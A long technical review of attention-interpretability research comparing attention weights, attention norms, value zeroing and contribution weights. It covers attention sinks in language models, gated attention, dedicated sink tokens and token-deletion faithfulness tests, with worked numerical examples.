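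In Ferrando's deletion test on verb number, norms that include the residual connection and the first normalisation clearly beat attention weights, whereas in the blanking test both correlate with the effects at around zero or below. These results don't necessarily conflict, because comprehensiveness depends on whether the top-ranked tokens include the decisive one, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of tokens that make no difference.

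### Why a more complete norm scored worse

The residual connection is added only to the masked position's own term. For the other tokens, "norms with residual" are identical to plain attention norms, so the cue's rank among the context words does not change. Yet the probing correlation falls from 0.52 to −0.35, so the scores that the team rescaled must include the masked position's own.

This puts any norm that includes the residual connection at a disadvantage. Suppose the cue has a norm of 2 and the other context words have norms that add up to 2, so the cue's share is 0.5. If the residual connection gives the mask's own term a norm of 16, the cue's share drops to 0.1, although the layer still uses the cue in the same way. Including the mask also lowers the ranking measure, which equals 1 divided by the cue's rank when there is a single cue token. If the mask always ranks first, even a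 perfect ordering of the context words scores only 0.5.

Value zeroing avoids this penalty because it leaves the residual connection out of a token's score for itself. Part of its advantage over the extended norms therefore comes from this omission. Plain attention norms also leave out the residual connection, so they are the fairer comparison, and value zeroing's advantage over them is smaller (0.26 against 0.19 in the blanking test before fine-tuning, and 0.31 against 0.14 after it).

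Including the residual connection improved the scores in the GlobEnc experiment, from 0.44 to 0.73 on SST-2, but lowered them in the blanking test. Both experiments used rollout, which has to account for what a token keeps from one layer to the next. The experiments used different tasks and standards of comparison, and neither study explains why the results differ.

The first normalisation causes a separate problem when a norm is measured halfway through a layer whose two normalisations counteract each other, as in the example with the factors of 10 and 0.1. Many left-to-right language models instead normalise hidden states before attention, so their residual connection adds the attention output directly and this problem doesn't arise at that point. The next normalisation still rescales the coordinates.

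### What the cue words assume

The agreement test treats the cue as the correct answer in every layer. But BERT needs to bring the grammatical number of "pictures" to the masked position only once, and the residual connection can carry it through the later layers. The information may also pass through another word. If an early layer copies the plural from "pictures" to "of", and a later layer copies it from "of" to the mask, a faithful score for the later layer should be high for "of". The test would count this as an error.

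The test also assumes that the sentence contains no other source of the same information. This is doubtful for one of the team's examples, "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", where BERT chooses between "themselves" and "herself". "Many", "teenagers" and "were" all mark the plural, and BERT could rely on any of them. High accuracy shows that BERT picks up the grammatical number, but it doesn't show which word BERT gets it from.

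Finally, giving the cue a larger share isn't always more accurate. The masked position has to represent things other than number, such as that the missing word is a verb, and other words help with that. The cue's share therefore measures plausibility, much as the gold alignments did for translation. The blanking test partly makes up for this because it doesn't depend on a judgement about which word should matter.

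### The same comparison in speech recognition

Later in 2023, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues applied both methods to models that transcribe spoken French, in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model that transcribes "les livres" has to get the plural from the cue "les". The study used 1,000 recordings from a public corpus. The cue is a determiner before a noun in 720 of them, a pronoun before a verb in 257, and a noun phrase before a verb in 23. All five models had transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly in every recording.

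Three of the models belong to the Whisper family, in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder generates the text token by token. The other two, based on wav2vec 2.0, have only an encoder. A spoken word covers 19 encoder positions on average, so the researchers averaged attention weights and norms over all pairs of positions in the two words. For value zeroing, they zeroed all positions of the cue at once. They also averaged the norms of the separate heads instead of summing the heads' vectors first, so this measure ignores cancellation between heads.

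Attention norms and value zeroing largely agreed, though value zeroing indicated a stronger reliance on the cue in Whisper's decoder. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform, so the researchers learned little from them. In one of the encoder-only models, norms and value zeroing both scored the cue highest in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15. In the medium-sized Whisper model, the cue scored little higher in most encoder layers than in an untrained copy of the model, but it scored high in the decoder, where the ambiguous word drew on the written form of the cue.

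Mohebbi and colleagues checked this by removing the cue. Silencing it in the recording made the encoder-only models much less confident in the correct spelling. The Whisper models' confidence hardly changed as long as the decoder still had the written cue, but they lost much of it when the researchers replaced the written cue with an unknown token. This confirms where each type of model gets the grammatical number from. It doesn't show which of the two scores is more accurate, since both had identified the same source.

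A probe for singular and plural gave partial support. In the encoder-only models, its accuracy jumped in the middle layers, notably at layer 10. It also jumped at layer 20 of the medium-sized Whisper model's encoder, one of the few encoder layers where the cue had scored higher. In the decoders the probe was uninformative, because its accuracy was very high even for untrained models, since the written word ("livre" or "livres") already shows the number.

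## The first token in large language models

Left-to-right language models also concentrate attention on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first one in the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They also evicted the sinks and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, a test that is missing for BERT's separators.

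### Evicting the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues wanted models to process texts far longer than their training texts. A simple way to save memory is to cache only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5. Without the first four tokens, Llama-2-13B gave the correct token a probability about 950 times lower, as a geometric average.

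When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the meaning of those tokens hardly matters. A slower method also discards the original first tokens, but recomputes all keys and values from the recent tokens at every step. It achieves about the same perplexity, presumably because the first token in the recent window becomes the new sink.

Eviction harms some models much more than others. The table gives perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of constant size (4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others).

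| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models generally need several first tokens, but Llama-2-7B is the only model in this table that does. They suggest that models spread the role over several tokens when their training texts don't all begin with the same one. Llama 2's developers added a beginning-of-text token but then cut the texts into pieces, so most pieces began with an arbitrary token.

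Xiao and colleagues attribute the attention sink to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. Training turns the first token into a sink most easily because all later tokens can attend to it.

As in the four-token example, evicting a heavily weighted token can change the output a lot even if its vector is short. Let α be the sink's attention weight, s its transformed vector, and w the head's output after eviction, which is the average of the other tokens' transformed vectors under their rescaled weights. The output before eviction is then

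y = αs + (1 − α)w

Value zeroing changes the output by α‖s‖, and eviction changes it by α‖s − w‖. The first token's average weight α in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.7. If α is 0.7, s has length 0.1 and w has length 1, value zeroing changes the output by 0.07, and eviction changes it by 0.63 to 0.77, depending on the angle between s and w.

Evicting the sink also changes the balance between heads. Suppose that in each of two heads, the sink's value vector is zero and the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, w, has length 1. If one head gives the sink a weight of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.99, their outputs have lengths of 0.5 and 0.01. After eviction both outputs have length 1, so the head that contributed almost nothing now contributes as much as the other. This happens in every layer where heads use the sink.

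### How short the sink's value vector is

Two 2024 papers, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu and colleagues) and *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo and colleagues), reported that the attention sink has a short value vector. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured this in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They divided the length of the first token's value vector, before the output matrix is applied, by the typical length in the same head.

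The median ratios lie between 0.05 and 0.30, or about 3 to 20 times shorter than typical. Mudarisov and colleagues give the range as 3 to 10 times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

They also found that the other tokens in a head have value vectors of nearly equal length. If the lengths remain nearly equal after multiplication by the output matrix, ranking ordinary tokens by attention norm gives nearly the same order as ranking them by weight, and the norm mainly separates the sink from the rest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone do report large differences in ‖f(x)‖ in Llama-3.1-8B, even between tokens with the same attention weight. But they pooled all layers and heads, so much of that variation may be between heads.

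The first token, the attention sink, can rank first even when its value vector is short. For each token that a head updates, Mudarisov and colleagues identified the source token with the largest product of attention weight and value norm. They then labelled the head by the kind of source that ranked highest most often. This was the first token in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B. In the other three models, the top source in half or more of the heads was usually neither the first token nor the current one.

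In the eviction example, the sink can have the highest attention norm. Its weight of 0.7 and vector length of 0.1 give a norm of 0.07. The remaining weight of 0.3 may be spread over a thousand tokens, and a word with a vector of length 1 would need more than 0.07 of it to rank higher. Ranking the sink first is misleading for someone looking for informative words, but right for someone deciding what to keep in the cache.

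### A very large hidden state and a short value vector

The sink's hidden state is unusually long. The 2024 paper *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that a few of its coordinates are far larger than anything in other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these numbers arise and how they lead to large attention weights:

1. An early feed-forward network writes very large numbers into a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its hidden state, and this function turns almost any token towards the direction that triggers the large numbers. In each of seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary entries triggered them when placed first.
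2. Later layers add their own outputs to the hidden state, but in the affected coordinates these are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The large numbers persist until a layer near the end adds similar numbers with the opposite sign.
3. Before each attention step, the model normalises the hidden state h to √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates. The result always has length √d. The few large coordinates take up nearly all of this length, and the rest shrink to almost zero. Since the large coordinates also keep nearly the same proportions, the normalised vector is almost identical in every text.
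4. The key matrix turns this vector into a nearly constant key. In some heads, this key is closer to the queries of ordinary tokens than the keys of other tokens are, so the sink gets most of the weight.

Periods and line breaks can develop the same way as the first token. In early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token attends only to itself.

Sun and colleagues derive the last step for keys, but the same reasoning should apply to values. The sink's value vector is then a nearly fixed combination of a few rows of the value matrix. Training can make this vector short with little effect on ordinary tokens, for which the coordinates that multiply those rows are only a few among thousands.

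For example, suppose hidden states have four coordinates and are normalised to length 2. An ordinary token (1, 1, 1, 1) stays the same, while a sink (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). If the rows of the value matrix are (0.05, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the ordinary token's value vector is (2.05, 2), with a length of 2.86, and the sink's is about (0.104, 0.004), with a length of 0.10. The sink's hidden state is 500 times longer than the ordinary token's, but its value vector is over 27 times shorter. A token with a large hidden state can therefore have a short value vector, but it doesn't always. If the first row were (5, 0), the sink's value vector would have a length of about 10.

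Sinks do not require large hidden states either. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, varying one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table, which comes from Gu and colleagues, measures how common sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
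| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

In the third and fourth models, attention sinks are common but no activations are very large. The last model has enormous activations but few sinks. The norm of a hidden state is therefore a poor substitute for either the attention weight or the value norm.

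### Whether the sink is passive

One interpretation is that the attention sink is a passive no-op. Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* that it limits how much information mixes between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers can make the tokens' hidden states hard to tell apart, and no-ops slow this process.

The last row of the table fits this view. The sink ratio collapsed when the training loss covered only positions preceded by long text. Sun and colleagues also observed that, apart from the sink, heads with sinks attend mainly to nearby tokens. They conclude that the sink lets a head ignore distant text when only the last few words matter, as often happens early in a text.

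Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that the attention sink actively suppresses information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's transformed vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors of other tokens, while those vectors average about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative cosines between the sink and other tokens in all five of their models, with medians of −0.1 to −0.2. They interpret this as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op.

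The sink's vector has a cosine of −0.2 with the vectors of individual tokens, but it opposes their average more strongly. If n vectors of length 1 have pairwise cosines of 0.2, the squared length of their average is 0.2 + 0.8/n, so for large n the average has a length of about 0.45. The sink's cosine with this average is −0.2/0.45, or about −0.45. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that when a head averages over many tokens, the many small attention weights add up to an unwanted drift in the direction that ordinary tokens share, and that the sink's vector cancels part of it.

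Direction also affects how much the sink contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well different factors predict the first token's signed share of the layer's output. The attention weight alone explained 8% of the variance, and the attention norm relative to the output's length explained 16%. The cosine with the output explained 52% by itself, and 73% when multiplied by the vector's relative length. This share depends on direction by definition, so the comparison doesn't show which factor matters most for the model's predictions.

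#### Shrinking the sink's vector

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the vector matters for predictions by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each rose steadily as the factor fell to zero. They argue that if the vector were a passive placeholder, shrinking it should have had little effect.

Unlike eviction, shrinking the vector doesn't rescale the other weights. The harm must therefore start with the loss of the vector itself, which is good evidence against a strict no-op.

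The rise in perplexity when the sink's vector is replaced with zero is weaker evidence that the vector works by opposing the other tokens' vectors. If the sink's vector is nearly the same in every text, it acts like a bias, because the head adds a fixed vector in proportion to the sink's weight. Later layers were trained with this addition present, so removing it could harm them whatever its direction. A better test would replace the vector with one of the same length that is perpendicular to the other tokens' vectors. If perplexity rose as much as with a zero vector, the opposition would be what matters.

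Cunningham and Muça Cirone also plotted head outputs by direction. Short outputs normally lie outside the cone that contains 90% of the ordinary tokens' vectors, but they move into it when the sink's vector, s, is set to zero. This is almost inevitable, because without s the output is (1 − α)w, which points in the same direction as the average of the ordinary vectors.

#### The output norm as a function of the sink's weight

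Squaring y = αs + (1 − α)w gives Cunningham and Muça Cirone's formula for the length of a head's output:

‖y‖ ≈ √(α²‖s‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

Here κ is the length of w, and γ is the dot product of s and w. For a single query the formula is exact. The approximation is to treat κ and γ as constants for each head, which fits well in most layers. (The main text of the paper describes κ as the average length of the ordinary vectors. The derivation requires the length of their average, which is smaller unless they all point the same way.)

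The output is shortest at

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ‖s‖²)

For instance, suppose κ is 1, s has a length of 0.2, and their cosine is −0.4, so γ is −0.08. These values are consistent with the measurements above. The table gives the length of the output with the sink intact, with its vector set to zero, and after eviction.

| Sink weight | Intact | Vector set to zero | Evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1 |
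| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 |

The minimum is at a weight of 0.9. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found such minima below 1 in practice and attribute them to the opposing directions, but perpendicular vectors (γ = 0) also produce a minimum below 1, at a weight of 0.96 in this example. Opposition moves the minimum further from 1 and lowers its value slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17.

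Most of the suppression in the table comes from the attention weight. At a weight of 0.7, the sink reduces the output from 1 to 0.30 by taking weight from other tokens, and the sink's opposing vector lowers it only to 0.28. Above a weight of 0.8, the vector makes the output longer than a zero vector would, and mainly adds its own direction to the output.

The two readings conflict only if "passive" means that the sink's vector has no effect. The shrinking experiment is evidence against this for Llama-3.1-8B, and Barbero's argument doesn't depend on it. Mixing depends on how much information arrives from other tokens, which is the term (1 − α)w. A nearly constant vector s carries almost no information about the text, so the head can add it, and later layers can use it, without increasing the mixing. The sink can therefore limit mixing through its weight and supply a useful constant through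 its vector.

### Other ways for a head to output nothing

If sinks exist because heads need a way to output nothing, giving heads another way to do so should make sinks rarer. Bondarenko and colleagues pursued this idea in *Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (2023) to reduce the extreme activations that make it hard to store a model at lower numerical precision.

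One option is to add 1 to the softmax denominator, so that the attention weights can sum to less than 1. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. Xiao and colleagues trained three 160-million-parameter models to compare this zero sink with an ordinary softmax and with a trainable sink token at the start of every text. The table gives the models' perplexities on one book, with a cache of 1,024 tokens. For the third model, the first token is the trained sink.

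| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Trained sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The trained token was sufficient by itself, but the model with the zero sink still relied on its first tokens. One possible reason is that the zero sink's key can't be trained. Its dot product with every query is 0, so a head can give it a large weight only by making the dot products with all the other tokens strongly negative. Another possible reason is that its value vector is also zero, so it can't add a useful constant to the head's output. Xiao's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it fixes both the key and the value at zero.

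#### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct solution in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The model multiplies the attention output by a gate between 0 and 1, and a gate close to 0 suppresses the head's output whatever its attention weights are. Sun and colleagues tested several versions on their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
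|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed after training, one gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

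Attention sinks nearly disappear only when the gate depends on the current hidden state and can suppress heads or coordinates separately. This is strong evidence that sinks normally act as gates. A head needs to be active for some tokens and inactive for others, which a fixed gate can't allow. Perplexity barely changes, so a model trained with a suitable gate doesn't need sinks to predict well.

Gating also changes how to compute the attention norm. In the version that *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes, the gate acts on the head's output before the output matrix. A norm that omits the gate can assign a large contribution to a token even when the gate has silenced the head. With one gate per coordinate, a token's transformed vector also depends on the token that the head is updating, so it's no longer the same for every later token.

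#### A dedicated sink token in diffusion language models

Zhang and colleagues studied sinks in diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masks and fill it in over several steps. Every token can attend to every other, so no token has the first token's special position. Sinks still form, often at masks, but they move from one step to the next. Their value vectors are short before the output matrix is applied. The average norm was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in one such model, LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in another, Dream.

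Zhang and colleagues added a token that attends only to itself but is visible to all others. They trained a model with 500 million parameters, starting from the weights of a left-to-right model. The extra token raised its accuracy on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) from 44.7% to 55.5%, and on sentence completion (HellaSwag) from 35.2% to 48.9%. Accuracy fell on one of the eight tests, from 40.3% to 37.8%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the gains on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag shrank to 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points. Gated attention helped the smaller model less than the extra token did, and it made the larger model worse, lowering its ARC-Easy accuracy from 65.5% to 53.0%.

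The new token worked about as well at the end of the sequence as at the beginning, and adding two or four tokens did not clearly improve results further. In the middle layers, the new token received a large share of the attention and had a much shorter value vector than other tokens.

In another version, Zhang and colleagues fixed the token's value vector at zero in every layer but left its key trainable. The model scored 55.7% on the science questions and 48.8% on sentence completion, nearly the same as with a trainable value vector. A zero vector can't oppose anything or act as a bias, so these models don't need a sink whose value vector does either. This also suggests that Xiao's zero sink did worse because of its fixed key rather than its zero value, although the two experiments used different kinds of model.

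The result is compatible with the shrinking experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained their model with the zero vector from the start of its conversion to a diffusion model, so the rest of the network could adapt. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed a vector from an already trained model that had learned to use it.

### Images, and sinks with long value vectors

Sinks also occur outside text. Sun and colleagues cite reports of them in vision-language models and in audio-visual speech recognition. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a paper on image transformers, for the view that sinks act as implicit biases. These reports support the idea that sinks are a general feature of transformers, but the short value vectors described above were observed in language models.

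Even in language models, not every sink has a short vector. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They computed the average attention each token receives from later tokens and gave the classifier the highest of these scores from each head. They tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt, typically the beginning-of-text token, while lower-ranked sinks were increasingly often in the model's answer.

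Binkowski and colleagues report that the classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, although it received only attention weights. Such a sink has both a large weight and a long value vector, so it can dominate a head's output, which the first token usually can't. Unlike the attention weight, the attention norm distinguishes these two kinds of sink.

Part of Binkowski and colleagues' evidence is indirect. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention outputs differ most in length between false and correct answers in the same middle layers that matter most to the classifier. But a head's output can also become longer because the first token receives less weight, with no change in any value vector. They note that the pattern doesn't hold in every layer and that they haven't shown a causal link. Researchers could test for a causal link by shrinking the value vectors of the attention sinks in the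 answer, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did for the first token, and checking whether the model makes fewer false statements.

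## Removing tokens ranked by weight, norm and direction

The attention norm measures how long a token's contribution is but ignores its direction. In the four-token example, words B and C contribute (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4). Each has a norm of 0.4, but they cancel and add nothing to the output. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore proposed a score that includes direction. They compared it with weights and norms by deleting tokens in four language models.

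### A signed share of the output

Let o be the attention output. The contribution weight of token j is

c_j = α_j · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, f(x_j))

The three factors are the attention weight α_j, the length of the transformed vector f(x_j) relative to that of the output o, and the cosine of the angle between f(x_j) and o. Their product is the signed component of α_j f(x_j) along o, as a fraction of the length of o. Since the terms α_j f(x_j) add up to o, these fractions add up to 1.

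In the example, o is (0.3, 0), and the shares are −1 for the separator, 2 for word A, and 0 for B and C. Zeroing the value vector of a token with share c leaves 1 − c times the output in its original direction. Without the separator, the output is twice as long. Without word A, it has the same length but points the opposite way. Word B's vector is perpendicular to o, so zeroing it leaves the component along o unchanged but still moves the output by 0.4, which is more than the output's length. The contribution weight misses this change because it measures only how much of the present output comes from a token. The norm measures how far the output would move without the token.

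One can compute c for a single head or a whole layer. In the deletion tests, o is the sum of all the heads' outputs, so the shares add up to 1 across all tokens and heads. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 within each head, even one that adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

### Deleting the top and the bottom of each ranking

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K (school maths problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), using texts of up to 512 tokens. In each head, a token's score was its average over all the positions that can attend to it. They set the transformed vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much perplexity rose. If a ranking is faithful, perplexity should rise a lot in this test and little in a second one, in which they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens.

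They ranked tokens by attention weight, by attention norm, by the norm divided by ‖o‖, and by the absolute value of the contribution weight. Attention weights did worst, norms did better, and contribution weights did best. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. The order was nearly the same on both datasets. On FineWeb-Edu, the curve for attention weights in DeepSeek-7B had a different shape when the top-ranked tokens were removed first, but the usual order returned as more tokens were removed.

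They also deleted low-ranked tokens from Llama-3.1-8B while it worked on tasks such as MMLU (exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). When they ranked tokens by contribution weight, they could delete a larger share of them without lowering the model's accuracy.

The ranking uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. In the four-token example, the order is word A, the separator, then B and C. Cunningham and Muça Cirone don't report a ranking by signed values.

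Norms lost this test even though, for a single token, the norm is exactly the size of the change that zeroing makes to the layer's attention output. The tests delete many vectors at once, and the norm of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their norms. Suppose that 100 tokens each contribute 0.1 along the output and 1 at right angles to it, in unrelated directions. Deleting them all moves the output by 10 along its own direction and by about 10 sideways (√100 × 1), or about 14 in total. Another 100 tokens each contribute 0.5 along the output and 0.5 sideways, again in unrelated directions. Their norms are smaller, 0.71 against 1, but deleting them moves the output by about 50, because the parts along the output all add up. Norms would still rank the first group above the second, while contribution weights would reverse that order.

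Dividing the norm by ‖o‖ helped only slightly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone interpret this improvement as a sign that each head's influence on the layer matters. But ‖o‖ is the same for all heads and tokens at a given position, so dividing by it can't change how they rank there. It only gives positions with short outputs more influence on a token's average score.

Averaging also biases all four scores. In a text of 512 tokens, a token at position 500 with an average weight of 0.1 receives a total weight of 1.3 from 13 positions. A token at position 12 with an average of 0.01 receives a total of 5 from 501 positions. Averaging ranks the later token higher, although the earlier one can affect far more predictions.

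### Lost content and shorter outputs

Zeroing removes a token's vector without giving its weight to other tokens, so it can also shrink the output vector. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) examines how much this matters. Let M be the total attention weight of the kept tokens, and let μ_S and μ_T be the weighted average vectors of the kept and deleted tokens. The full output is Mμ_S + (1 − M)μ_T. Deleting tokens without rescaling gives an error of (1 − M)‖μ_T‖, and rescaling the remaining weights gives an error of (1 − M)‖μ_S − μ_T‖. If M is 0.3 and the two averages have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, the error is 0.70 without rescaling and 0.31 with it. The paper reports that rescaling can substantially reduce the number of tokens that must be kept, though the effect varies between models.

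This may give contribution weights an advantage in the deletion tests, because zeroing the tokens with the largest positive shares is the fastest way to shrink the output along its original direction. If a small output norm itself harms the model's performance, part of the damage is unrelated to which information was lost. The advantage might disappear if the remaining weights were rescaled. For the cache, where they are rescaled, Zhang and colleagues report in *DropKV* that a score based on a value vector's distance from the output outperforms norms and a score based on direction.

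Another objection to deletion tests, discussed by Huang and Chan (2026) in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, is that removing tokens outright produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. A softer test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, but a method whose scores average 0.6 then keeps three times as many words as one averaging 0.2, and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives them all the same average. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's comparison doesn't need this correction because it deletes the same fraction of tokens for every score.

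Huang and Chan also distinguish tests that keep the original attention weights throughout from tests in which the model recomputes them after the deletion. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests, a deletion leaves the weights in its own layer unchanged, but later layers compute new weights from the altered hidden states. The rise in perplexity therefore includes the effect of changed attention weights in later layers.

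### What happened when sinks could be removed

For their main results, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not delete attention sinks, because they wanted to measure the importance of tokens that carry meaning. They classified a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the beginning-of-text token was above 0.95.

Without this protection, deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once. Deleting those with the largest contribution weights, which rank the sinks much lower, made performance decline gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly identify the sinks as the most critical tokens. But they define a ranking as more faithful when deleting its top tokens does more damage. The collapse shows that the models depend on their sinks, as the experiment with shrinking the first token's vector also suggested, so ranking the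 sinks highly was correct in this respect.

The opposite test, which deletes low-ranked tokens first, supports this. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scores ranked them low, so the test removed them early and the model deteriorated sooner than models with a single sink. Protecting the sinks makes sense for someone looking for the words behind a prediction. But with the sinks protected, the main results support only the claim that contribution weights are the best of the four scores for ranking the remaining tokens.

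### How much each factor explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also asked which of the three factors accounts for the differences in contribution weight between tokens. They sampled 5 million values from Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a line through zero for each factor and for each product of two factors. The table gives the share of the variance each line explains on FineWeb-Edu. The figures for GSM8K are within 0.03 of these.

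| Predictor | Tokens after the first | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For tokens after the first, adding length to the weight raises the explained variance from 0.449 to 0.579, while adding direction raises it to 0.834. When the first token is included, length (0.489) helps more than direction (0.305). The first token combines very large weights with a short vector, so a prediction that ignores length greatly overestimates its share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's summary that direction matters more than magnitude at all positions doesn't fit the results that include the first token.

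These regressions predict Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own measure, and all three factors together would explain 100% of it by definition. The figures therefore show which factors vary, not which ones matter for the model's predictions. Direction also has a built-in advantage because the cosine is the only factor that can be negative. The average cosine is about 0.01, with values spread around zero, so vectors often point against the output, and any predictor without the cosine gets the sign of those tokens wrong.

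#### Equal lengths and equal angles

Within a single head, direction may change the ranking less than these figures suggest. Suppose that all transformed vectors in a head have length L and that every pair of them has the same cosine r. Leaving the sink aside, token k's dot product with the head's output is

f(x_k)·o = L² (α_k + r(1 − α_k))

Its contribution weight is then proportional to α_k(r + (1 − r)α_k). For r between 0 and 1, this increases with α_k, so weights, norms and contribution weights all rank the tokens in the same order.

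Value vectors before the output matrix come fairly close to this. Their lengths are nearly equal, and Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine between them of about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. But a median can hide large differences between pairs, and the output matrix can change both lengths and angles.

If r is 0, the contribution weight is α_k²/Σα², so attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This squaring may explain why contribution weights are more concentrated than attention weights or norms in Llama-3.1-8B. Their average entropy over tokens after the first is 2.27, equivalent to an even split among about 10 tokens, compared with 2.61 (about 14 tokens) for attention weights and 2.58 (about 13) for norms. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the greater concentration to a geometric filter that favours tokens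 aligned with the output. However, squaring would produce some concentration even if all the vectors were perpendicular to one another, because a heavily weighted token pulls the output towards itself.

Much of the improvement in the deletion tests may therefore come from comparisons between heads. The main tests set one cut-off for each layer, so vectors from different heads are ranked together. A weight of 0.3 ranks the same in every head, whereas the norm also reflects differences in vector length between heads, and the contribution weight depends on how well each vector's direction matches the layer's output as well. Deleting the same fraction of tokens in every head would show how much of the improvement remains without comparisons between heads.

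### The first token's share

The same paper gives the first token's average score in three Llama models on FineWeb-Edu.

| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Attention norm | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

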